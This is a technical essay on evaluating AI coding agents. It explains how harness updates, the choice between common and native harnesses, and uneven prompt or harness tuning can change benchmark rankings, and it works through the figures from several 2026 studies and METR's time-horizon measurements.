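Developers update harnesses far more often than models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode, 12.4 for Codex and 10 for Qwen Code, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Some harnesses also install updates automatically. If a tester runs the old model in Codex a month before the new one, Codex could go through about 50 releases between the two tests.

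Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the effect of such updates by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. They ran 35 consecutive stable releases of Qwen Code with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server. Each release attempted 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

The share of solved tasks did not improve significantly from the first release to the last, and some early versions did better than later ones. Later versions also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls for the same result. Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that talks to the model and the code that manages the conversation history. Every change that the researchers linked to a particular drop had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the harness's code works, not how well an agent does with it.

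The study is too small to detect a shift of a few points between two neighbouring releases, because a score based on 100 attempts can have a standard error of up to five points. Each task also had a ten-minute limit. If later versions do more work per task, more of their runs may have hit the limit, which would hide an improvement. The study also covers only one model, in the harness built for it. Still, tokens and calls doubled while the weights stayed the same, which is enough to mislead anyone who compares two models on cost.

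Users often do blame the model for such changes, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues found in public complaints about several agents. The arithmetic shows how the mistake comes about. Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the score of release *m* in harness version *h*. The difference that a user notices after updating both is

*S*(new, *h*₂) − *S*(old, *h*₁) = [*S*(new, *h*₁) − *S*(old, *h*₁)] + [*S*(new, *h*₂) − *S*(new, *h*₁)].

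The first bracket is the effect of the new model in the old harness, and the second is the effect of the new harness on the new model. Suppose the old model in the old harness solves 62 tasks out of 100, and the new model in the new harness solves 60. If the new model solves 66 in the old harness, the model change gained four tasks and the harness update lost six. Without running that third combination, we would see only the net loss of two.

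According to Pi's notes for November 2026, version 1.6.0 changed both the model and the harness for anyone who hadn't named a model release, because the default OpenAI model became GPT-6.2 Sol. The same version changed the file search so that the pattern `src/*.ts` no longer finds files in `pkg/src`. The same call from a model can therefore return a different result. Releasebot lists a fix five days later for a bug that had started GPT-6 requests at medium reasoning effort on one type of OpenAI account, whatever the user had chosen. Before the fix, a comparison at "high" effort on such an account would have started GPT-6 at medium.

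### Replaying recorded conversations

A tester can avoid most of these problems by sending recorded conversations to both releases through one fixed version of the harness, using the same kind of replay that exposes faults in the serving path. To keep the harness fixed, the tester switches off automatic updates and saves the prompts, tool schemas and limits with the results. The tester also needs to specify each model by its exact release name, never by a default or a name like "latest".

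The conversations should come from ordinary work, and most should be long, because short prompts revealed no errors in Ronacher's case. Sessions saved because they went wrong are useful for finding a cause, but they should be kept in a separate group because they exaggerate how often the error occurs. The set also needs cases where the right response is to make no call. Without them, a release that merely calls tools more often would look better than it is, as GPT-4 did on a test made up only of primes.

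The tester cuts each conversation just before a tool call, sends the history to the old and new releases several times each, and checks each resulting call against the schema without running it. The share of calls that fail this check is the release's rejection rate. For a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, the tester needs 14 attempts if the error occurs 20% of the time and 149 if it occurs 2% of the time. The tester should spread those attempts over many conversations, because repeating one conversation shows only how often the error occurs in that conversation.

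To measure how well a release recovers from errors, the tester returns the harness's real error message and lets the model try again. A release that makes few errors gives too few cases for this, so the tester should also give both releases the same recorded mistakes, with their error messages, and have them continue from there.

Measuring task success requires complete runs with working tools. A replay stops at the next call, so if the new release makes a different call from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened afterward.

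Conversations recorded with the old release contain its reasoning, and harnesses differ in what they do with it. Until version 1.3.0, Pi passed it to the new model as ordinary text, and the new model could then start writing its own reasoning into the visible answer. Later versions leave it out. But leaving out reasoning halved the error rate of Opus 4.8, so replaying old conversations could hide half of the new release's errors. The test therefore also needs some conversations that the new release produced.

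Testers can't always keep the same settings for a new release. GPT-6.2 doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so testers can't exactly match the setup of an older model that ran without reasoning. The best they can do is choose the nearest setting, report it, and compare token counts as well as scores.

With the three measures side by side, an invented result might look like this:

| | Old release | New release | New release, strict decoding |
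|---|---|---|---|
| Edit calls rejected | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Rejections corrected at the next attempt | 90% | 95% | none to correct |
| Tasks solved | 60% | 66% | 67% |

The sensible choice here is to switch to the new release and turn on strict decoding. The third column supports this because strict decoding is the only change from the second column. Someone who looked only at rejections would keep the old release, while someone who looked only at solved tasks would switch without strict decoding and have one in five edits made twice.

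Changing one factor at a time matters most when a fix seems to work. For example, removing earlier reasoning would also have reduced the rejections in Pi, but the model might then have had to work out its plan again, and only the score for solved tasks would show that.

Comparing the two releases in a fixed harness shows whether to swap the model and leave everything else alone. This comparison favours the old release, because the developer tuned the harness to it. A second round should therefore tune the harness to the new release in the same way, and then switch off the old workarounds one by one. For example, running Opus 4.5 with and without the context resets would show that the resets had become unnecessary, even if the agent's overall score gave no cause for concern.

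## Choosing the harness in which each model is tested

A developer upgrading from one release to the next already has a harness, but someone comparing two model families has to choose one, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra the same 63 command-line tasks in several harnesses. Claude led by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trailed by 30.2 points in Pi. Both figures are correct, but neither shows which model is better in general.

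### Four ways to score a model

Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the share of tasks that model *m* solves in harness *h*. Let *h*₀ be a harness that every model shares, *h*ₘ the native harness of model *m*, and *H* a set of *k* harnesses. A tester can then give each model one of four scores:

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| In a common harness | *S*(*m*, *h*₀) | Which model does better in this particular harness? |
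| In the native harness | *S*(*m*, *h*ₘ) | Which developer's complete product does better? |
| Best over a set | max*ₕ*∈*H* *S*(*m*, *h*) | Which model does better if the user can pick the harness that suits it? |
| Average over a set | (1/*k*) Σ*ₕ*∈*H* *S*(*m*, *h*) | Which model does better if we don't know the harness in advance? |

The comparison is the difference between two models' scores of the same kind.

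Li and colleagues' data are detailed enough to work out all four. They ran five models in four harnesses that accept models from any developer: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. Each of these 22 pairings attempted 120 general terminal tasks (TUA-Bench), 99 professional tasks (ALE-CLI) and 63 hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4). On Terminal-Bench 4, which gives no partial credit, they solved this many tasks:

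| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 (DeepSeek Harness) |

Claude comes first of the five in OpenHands, but third in DeepSeek Harness and in Pi.

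For Claude and GPT, the native comparison is 31 tasks against 35, or −6.3 points for Claude. Claude's best result is 36 (OpenHands) and GPT's is 38 (Pi), a difference of −3.2 points. Over the four shared harnesses, Claude averages 25.75 tasks and GPT 34, which gives −13.1 points. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives these differences, Claude minus GPT, in points:

| Score | Terminal-Bench 4 | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI |
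|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness: OpenHands | +7.9 | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| Common harness: openJiuwen | −12.7 | −1.0 | −5.4 |
| Common harness: DeepSeek Harness | −17.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Common harness: Pi | −30.2 | −7.2 | −8.2 |
| Native harnesses | −6.3 | +5.2 | −2.0 |
| Best, native harness included | −3.2 | +2.5 | −4.2 |
| Average of the four common harnesses | −13.1 | −2.3 | −5.0 |

On ALE-CLI, GPT leads by every measure, so the choice of measure affects only the size of its lead. On TUA-Bench, Claude leads if we compare native harnesses or best scores, but GPT leads if we compare averages.

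Testing every model in a common harness favours the model whose habits happen to fit it, while testing each model in its native harness favours the developer who has built the better product around its model.

Comparing models by their best scores favours a model that depends heavily on its harness, because its results in harnesses that suit it badly don't count. Claude's results vary by 17 tasks across harnesses and GPT's by only seven, so Claude comes much closer to GPT on best scores than on averages. The comparison also favours whichever model the tester has tried in more harnesses, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a model is equally good in four harnesses, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its best score will be about 4 points too high on average, while the score of a model tried in only one harness will have no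 such upward bias.

Averaging scores across harnesses favours a model that works tolerably in all of them, but the result depends on which harnesses are included. GPT's average lead on Terminal-Bench 4 is 13.1 points, but it shrinks to 7.4 without Pi and grows to 20.1 without OpenHands. Comparing each model's best score is just as sensitive to this choice. Without Pi, GPT's best result is 35, and Claude leads by one task.

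All these figures count one run per task, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how much a rerun would change the scores, so a statistical test is needed to tell whether the reversal between OpenHands and Pi exceeds chance. The settings also differed between harnesses. Every harness requested "high" reasoning effort, but the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning. Codex shortens the conversation to fit a window of 272,000 tokens, while OpenHands had a million tokens and never shortened it. Li and colleagues had raised the limits in OpenHands because its default would have capped each response at 16,000 tokens. openJiuwen is a toolkit, so they assembled the coding agent themselves and, on two benchmarks, had it tell the model how much time remained. The scores therefore show that the harness matters, but not which part of it does.

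### The case for one common harness

Scores collected from separate papers rarely come from the same harness. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results for a list of well-known models on nine agent benchmarks. They found four or more of those models tested in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for a common harness in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. They argue that we can attribute a difference to the models only if we hold everything else fixed. Suppose two models each write a tool call with a stray comma, but one runs with a strict parser that rejects the call and the other with a lenient parser that repairs it. The first model fails and the second succeeds, although they made the same error.

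Zhu and colleagues propose standardizing how the harness stores history, calls tools and reads the model's output, while leaving the tasks and the choice of tools to each benchmark. Developers could keep improving products such as Claude Code, because the researchers treat "which model contributes more?" and "which product works best?" as separate questions.

Epoch AI's newsletter adds a practical reason not to customise the harness for each model. A tester who does so can keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises, and the result then partly measures the tester's effort. According to the newsletter, a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models. For finding out what the best agents can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code.

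Ye and colleagues followed the same principle in Claw-Eval, whose harness runs the same code for every model, as anyone can check in the published source. They rejected product harnesses because these differ in their tools and retry rules and change with every release, so nobody can reproduce a score after an update.

Identical harness code can still favour some models. Ye and colleagues modelled their harness on common ones, including Claude Code, and give two reasons to think it doesn't favour Claude. Other families lead on some measures, such as tasks with images and video, and several other models have fewer calls rejected than Claude does. Both could be true even if the harness favoured Claude. A model can lead despite a disadvantage, and a low rejection rate shows only that a model can fill in the schemas, not that it works well with the tools. Testing the models in a second harness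 with a different design would be a better test.

The wind tunnel comparison also has a weakness that Zhu and colleagues don't address. Which of two wings is better can depend on air speed, so engineers test at several speeds. Similarly, which of two models is better can depend on the harness. On a set of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which controls the browser through an automation library, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing every model in just one of these harnesses would therefore have favoured one developer, even though all the models were treated identically.

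General-purpose harnesses tend to produce lower scores than harnesses built for a particular benchmark. When Kapoor and colleagues compared the two, the specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software.

### Whether a minimal harness is neutral

A natural way around this problem is to use the simplest possible harness, because one with hardly any parts seems to contain little that could favour one model.

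Pi is a good test of this idea because it gives the model only four tools: read, edit, write and a shell. On all three benchmarks, the gap between Claude and GPT was wider in Pi than in Li and colleagues' other three shared harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude cost $20.28 per task in Pi and about $12.90 in OpenHands, where it solved nearly twice as many tasks.

When a harness lacks a component, the model has to do that component's job, and models differ in how well they do it. Pi's shell, for example, has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. GPT set its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell calls, and it had its best results on two benchmarks in Pi. Kimi K3 solved 7 tasks in Pi but 18 in openJiuwen, which limits commands by default.

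The experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues described earlier also supports this. SWE-Lego scored about three points higher than the Nebius model in OpenHands but 17 points higher in the minimal mini-swe-agent. A minimal harness therefore tests the particular skill of working without support.

The main advantage of a minimal harness is that it is easy to read, copy and keep unchanged, which makes results reproducible. For many testers, this is reason enough to use one. But they should report the result as the model's score with little support from the harness, because another model may improve more when the harness provides more support.

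### The case for native harnesses

Most people who pay for Claude Code use Claude in it, and a score from mini-swe-agent doesn't measure how well that product works. Native harnesses are therefore the right choice for someone deciding between subscriptions. They also make sense if post-training adapts a model to its developer's tools, because a common harness would then give unfamiliar tools to every model except the one whose tools it resembles.

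Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, measured how much the native harness adds. Their tasks require an agent to check facts before it acts, for instance to verify that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. They ran five models in their native harnesses and in a simple common loop built with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. Each model attempted the same 570 interactive cases three times in each harness. The table gives the percentage of cases solved, and the last column shows how uncertain each difference is:

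| Model | Native harness | Native | Inspect | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 | 0.0 to +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 | +1.1 to +7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 | −1.2 to +6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 | −11.2 to −2.5 |

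Four of the five models did better in their native harnesses than in the common one, but only DeepSeek's gain is clearly more than zero. GLM did clearly worse in its native harness. The ranking hardly changes, although Claude and Qwen swap the top two places. Claude leads GPT by 1.9 points in native harnesses and by 2.4 in the common one.

The effect was probably small partly because Lin and colleagues gave every harness the same tools for each task and kept each model's settings fixed across its two harnesses. The harnesses could still differ in their prompts and in how they ran the loop. For agents that edit code, familiar tools may account for much of the native advantage, and this test would miss that part.

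A model can also behave differently in two harnesses even when its totals are similar. Qwen solved 134 of the 570 cases in only one of its two harnesses, 75 in Qwen Code and 59 in Inspect. In cases that called for a single action, GLM acted too early 66% of the time in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it failed to act in 1% of these cases in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its total failure rate hardly changed. Someone who classified its errors in only one of these harnesses would get a misleading picture of the model.

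The main objection to native harnesses is that the result combines the effects of the model and the harness. The same problem arises when a developer updates both at once. To separate the effects, a tester has to run one model in the other's harness. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT in Claude Code, so it's unclear how much of Claude's 6.3-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4 comes from the model.

A model's score in its native harness is also useless to a company that builds its own agent on the model's interface. It doesn't always show the model's best performance either. On both TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower in its native DeepSeek Harness than in the three other harnesses tested.

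### Crossed comparisons

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two designs for comparing models on long tasks. A tester can lock one harness, describe it fully and limit the conclusion to that harness, or run a crossed comparison of models and harnesses and report how the ranking changes. They agree that the harness is part of any agent people use, and that the improvements it brings are real. But they argue that anyone who uses scores to rank models has to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

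They tried the crossed design on 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. The minimal harness keeps the whole history and doesn't retry failed tools. The improved one shortens the history, simplifies the tool descriptions and adds retries. The full one also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state after an error. The scores in percent were:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
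|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model ranks first in each of the three harnesses. A comparison locked to any one of them would have been properly controlled, but the winner would have depended on which harness was chosen.

Zhang and colleagues count how often two models swap places between two harnesses, and find six swaps in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, since each pair of models can swap in at most two of the three pairs of harnesses. But the count doesn't reflect the size of a lead, and some leads are tiny. In the improved harness, Kimi leads GPT by half a point, or one run out of 200. They also chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, which makes swaps likely.

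The smallest crossed design that they accept, with two models and two meaningfully different harnesses, can still miss a reversal in the models' ranking. Li and colleagues' four shared harnesses form six pairs, and Claude and GPT swap places on Terminal-Bench 4 only in the three pairs that include OpenHands. Testing only Pi and openJiuwen would have shown GPT ahead in both.

The other drawback is cost. By Li and colleagues' figures, running Claude and GPT on the 63 tasks costs $1,155 in OpenHands alone, $2,726 in OpenHands and Pi, and $7,011 in all four harnesses. On a fixed budget, each added harness leaves less money for repeated runs.

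That expense is worthwhile for a public claim that one model is the better agent. Someone who only wants to choose a model for an existing agent can test the candidates in that agent's harness alone. In both cases, an average should appear beside the separate scores, because the average alone hides reversals such as Claude's win in OpenHands despite GPT's average lead of 13.1 points.

### Auditing a table that mixes harnesses

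Published rankings often mix several of these designs. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on 69 long programming projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, every step builds on the agent's own earlier code, and a run counts as solved only if all steps pass. Each model attempted every project four times. The main results table lists the models by the share of runs solved, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. An appendix gives the harness and reasoning effort. Sorted by harness, the results look like this:

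| Harness and reasoning effort | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, max | Claude Opus 5.5: 18.5%; Claude Fable 5.1: 17.8%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 6.5%; Qwen 3.8 Max: 4.0%; MiMo 2.6 Pro: 2.9% |
| Codex CLI, max | GPT-6.1 Sol: 10.1%; GPT-6 Astra: 6.9% |
| mini-swe-agent, high | Gemini 4 Argon: 10.1% |
| Grok Build, xhigh | Grok 4.7: 1.4% |

Nine models make 36 pairs, and only 11 of those pairs share a harness.

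The table shows that in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than DeepSeek, Qwen or MiMo, and its 95% interval (11.6% to 25.7%) doesn't overlap with theirs. But of the four models, Claude Code is native only to Claude, so the result doesn't show how DeepSeek would do in DeepSeek Harness or Qwen in Qwen Code.

Claude and GPT were each tested in their native harness, so the comparison applies to the two products, each a model combined with its harness. Even the ranking of the products is uncertain, because GPT-6.1 Sol's interval (5.1% to 15.9%) overlaps with that of Claude Opus 5.5.

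Gemini's position in the table is the hardest to interpret. It ties with GPT-6.1 Sol at 10.1%, but Gemini ran in a minimal harness at an effort setting labelled "high", while GPT-6.1 Sol ran in its developer's own product at "max". The tie is not evidence that the models are equally good, and the table doesn't show which model the difference in setup helped.

Zeng and colleagues say that their results reflect each model together with its harness. Adding a harness column to the main table would keep that information with the results when readers copy them. More runs could also test the models in the same harness, since the tasks work in any harness that the test platform supports. Running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in mini-swe-agent would take 552 runs (2 × 69 × 4) and give results for three model families in one harness. The reasoning settings would also have to match.

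Some of the findings don't depend on the ranking. For example, all nine agents failed to solve the same 38 of the 69 projects, which shows how hard the benchmark was for the whole group.

### What a report has to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card". It describes the harness under seven headings: execution limits, tools, context, retries and stopping, logs, checks on the output, and permissions. A reader also needs to know how the tester reached the model and counted the runs. For GPT-6 Astra in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4, the main entries would be these:

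| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Model release, provider and reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI through OpenRouter, no other provider allowed, high effort |
| Harness version and any changes | Pi 0.84.4, no added prompts or skills |
| Tools | Read, edit, write and shell |
| Treatment of history | Pi shortens it near the window limit |
| Retries and stopping | No turn limit; the run ends if the output cap cuts off a response |
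| Time limits | Eight hours per task, no default limit per shell command |
| Runs and exclusions | One counted run per task; infrastructure failures rerun; a missing result counts as zero |
| Cost | $4.66 per task |

The version of Pi matters because 0.84.4 predates the switch to strict decoding by default. If Claude Opus 5 adds made-up fields to its edit calls, as Opus 4.8 did, a newer version could narrow the 30.2-point gap.

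Even a complete card doesn't show how the tester chose the harness. Someone with all of Li and colleagues' results could publish only the scores from Pi and describe Pi perfectly, without telling readers that Claude had won in OpenHands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this kind of selection. Testers should therefore decide which of the four scores they want before they run anything, and report every harness they tried, including the ones they dropped.

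## Adapting the harness to each model without favouring one

After choosing a harness, a tester has to decide whether to adapt it to each model. Using an identical harness can lower a model's score because the tool format is unfamiliar, but if the harness is customised, the score partly reflects the tester's work on that model.

Researchers call this work elicitation, meaning the effort to get a model to show what it can do. It can nearly double a score. In a study Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

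Tuning the setup for only one model can change the ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The public leaderboard for these models lets each developer choose the prompt for its own model. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranks meaningfully.

### Four levels of adaptation

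Some adaptations leave much more room for favouritism than others. Repairing the connection, for instance by replacing a parser that loses calls, leaves the least. Using the settings that the model's developer documents, such as the sampling temperature or the system message, leaves more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's public test code gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a lengthy system message and gives reasoning models none.

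At the third level, the tester tries several tool formats on practice tasks and keeps the one that each model handles best, such as the flat or the nested edit tool. At the fourth, the tester reads failed runs and rewrites the prompts to prevent those failures. Which levels are fair depends on what the comparison is for:

| Adaptation | Common harness | Native harnesses | Best result for each model |
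|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using documented settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a tool format on practice tasks | Only one format for all models | No | Yes, from the same list |
| Rewriting prompts after failures | Only one prompt for all models | No | Yes, within the same budget |

The rules for a common harness also apply to an average over several harnesses. In a native comparison, the developer has already done the work in the last two rows, and further changes would produce an agent that no customer uses. The last column suits someone who needs to know the most a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, uses a checklist to instruct its researchers to exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance.

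Repairs and tuning can be hard to tell apart. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones in its guidelines (2024). Testers may fix a spurious failure even during the final test, for instance by removing the cause and running the task again. They may reduce real failures only by working on practice tasks, and any that remain in the final test count against the model.

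A practical rule is that a repair restores what the model sent or should have received, while anything that changes the model's decisions is tuning. METR (2026) encountered both kinds of problem when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. The scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR repaired this by rescoring those runs. GPT-5 also ended many runs by offering further help, such as saving its changes, to a user who did not exist. A line in the prompt saying that nobody will reply might prevent this, but adding it would be tuning because it would change what the model decides to do.

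### Rankings after tuning each model's prompt

Companies usually tune the prompt to the model they have chosen. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that testers should therefore tune the prompt to each model before ranking models for a particular use. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight sets of tasks, ranging from school mathematics to reading delivery notes. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for each model and kept a new version only if it scored higher on separate validation examples.

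To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's τ. If no models tie, it is

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of model pairs that keep their order and *D* the number that swap. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average over the eight sets was 0.23, which means that roughly 62% of pairs kept their order. In school mathematics, a model with only 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

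That figure probably overstates the effect of tuning. Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimiser once per model, so they can't tell how much the ranking would change if they ran it again. Models with nearly equal scores swap places easily, and with five models a single swap lowers τ by 0.2.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. When each model used its best method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model used its best prompt. Aali and colleagues optimised the prompts without using the test questions, but they picked each model's best method by its test score, so part of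 the improvement may be luck.

Most of the improvement came from asking every model to reason step by step, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers added only about 0.1 points to that. With this one change, Claude led o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro by 3.5 points, so a tester could have found the reversal without tuning anything for a particular model.

The optimiser can also favour a model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compares six optimisers on eight models using 559 chess puzzles. The best optimiser differed from model to model. After tuning, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from the same family, guided the optimisation and may have written prompts that suited Flash Lite.

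These experiments all used single answers without tools. An agent's harness has many more parts to adjust, so the tester has more chances to help a model and to fit the harness to the tasks.

### Harnesses that fit the practice tasks too closely

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) gives an example of such fitting. An automatic search improved a harness in which GPT-OSS-20B sorts texts into categories. The original harness showed the model some labelled examples and read off its answer. The new one chose between three prompts: one for long category names, one for 30 or more short ones, and one for everything else. Thresholds like these probably reflect the practice tasks more than the model.

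On three new sets of texts, the new harness had at most a small advantage when the model answered each question once. When the model answered each question 64 times, the share of questions it got right at least once was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the new harness than with the original.

A harness can be tailored to the tasks used to develop it, even if it isn't tailored to the model being tested. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it without further changes. Claude improved from 68.0% to 76.0% on the development tasks, but only from 70.2% to 73.6% on other tasks. Testing only on the development tasks would have made Claude's gain look more than twice as large.

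### The expected best score after *k* attempts

Even with separate test tasks, a model's adapted score depends on how many versions of the harness the tester tries. Suppose we know how well a model does in *n* versions, with scores sorted from *s*₁, the lowest, to *s*ₙ, the highest. A tester picks *k* versions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The expected result is

*E*ₖ = Σ*ᵢ* *sᵢ* [(*i*/*n*)*ᵏ* − ((*i* − 1)/*n*)*ᵏ*].

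The bracketed term is the chance that *sᵢ* is the highest score drawn. This happens when all *k* draws come from the lowest *i* scores, but not all from the lowest *i* − 1.

Take two invented models and five versions each. Model A scores 40, 44, 46, 50 and 60, while model B scores 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. For A with two draws, the chances of each score being the best are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives an expected best of 51.7. The full results are:

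| Attempts per model | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 50.0 | B by 2.0 |
| 2 | 51.7 | 50.8 | A by 0.9 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 51.2 | A by 2.7 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 51.6 | A by 4.8 |

B is the better choice for a developer who will set up the harness once and leave it, while A is better for one who is able to experiment. Both conclusions are valid, but readers can't tell which one a single score supports unless *k* is reported with it.

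Unequal effort can change which model comes out ahead. A leads by 6.4 points when it gets five attempts and B gets one, but B leads by 3.6 points when the numbers of attempts are swapped.

The formula holds only if the tester can recognise the best version, but the tester has to choose by practice scores, which are noisy. With 50 practice tasks and a success rate around 50%, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, more than the whole spread of model B. Because the winning version may have scored highest by luck, the expected score on new tasks is lower than *E*ₖ.

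### A protocol with equal budgets

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems improve harnesses, and human testers can copy its design. Each system starts from a given harness, gets graded feedback on development and validation tasks, and can run only a fixed number of evaluations. It then submits one final version, which the benchmark scores on tasks the system could not access earlier. The benchmark also saves every intermediate version.

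The tester first divides the tasks into a practice set and a test set, keeping similar tasks together. Ten bugs from one software project, for example, should go into the same set, because a prompt that helps with one will probably help with the others. The tester then repairs the connection for every model, applies the documented settings and saves this version as the unadapted harness.

Next, every model gets the same budget, such as eight harness versions and 20 hours of an engineer's time. Both limits are needed because a tester could otherwise spend a week on each version for a favourite model, or use an automatic search to try hundreds of versions. Failed ideas should count towards both limits. The tester records the practice score after each attempt, so readers can see whether a model's score was still rising when its budget ran out.

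The tester then freezes one adapted harness per model and runs each model on the test set with both its adapted harness and the unadapted one. After that, the tester may only make repairs, and must rerun every affected model if a repair changes shared code. For models like A and B above, the final report might give scores of 48% and 50% with the unadapted harness, and 55% and 51% with the adapted harnesses after eight versions. The adapted scores alone would not show that A's lead depends on tuning.

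Equal tuning budgets don't guarantee equal benefit. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that less capable models are harder to optimise for. An engineer who has worked with Claude for a year will also get more out of 20 hours with Claude than with an unfamiliar model. A harness that began as a Claude product includes earlier work that isn't counted in the budget. A tester can reduce the last two problems by having different people tune the harness for each model and by starting from a harness that neither developer built.

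The token budget for each run needs a similar check. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 up to 16 million. Because Claude's results in Claude Code didn't clearly level off before the limit, METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary estimate barely changed, so the smaller budget probably hadn't limited Claude's results much.

### METR's uneven effort

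Elicitation can be uneven even in careful work, for example in METR's best-known measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models used the same harnesses with minor changes at most.

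Most models ran in a simple loop that carries out one command at a time. o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with using tools and acting as agents, so METR gave them different harnesses. The o1 harness generates six possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the best. METR developed its harnesses on separate tasks, which reduces the risk of fitting them to the test.

In these measurements, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29. Part of o1's lead may come from the extra work on its harness or the extra computation at each step. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as "a reasonable lower bound" and say that some models may be somewhat more capable. This is a sensible reading of each score, but it weakens the ranking, because Claude could still be the better model if both scores are only lower bounds.

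The problem is smaller for METR's main purpose, which was to measure a trend. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the time horizon would push back their forecast date for month-long tasks by only about 0.6 years. But this holds only if the shortfall stays about the same over time. If testers put more work into newer models, progress will look faster than it is.

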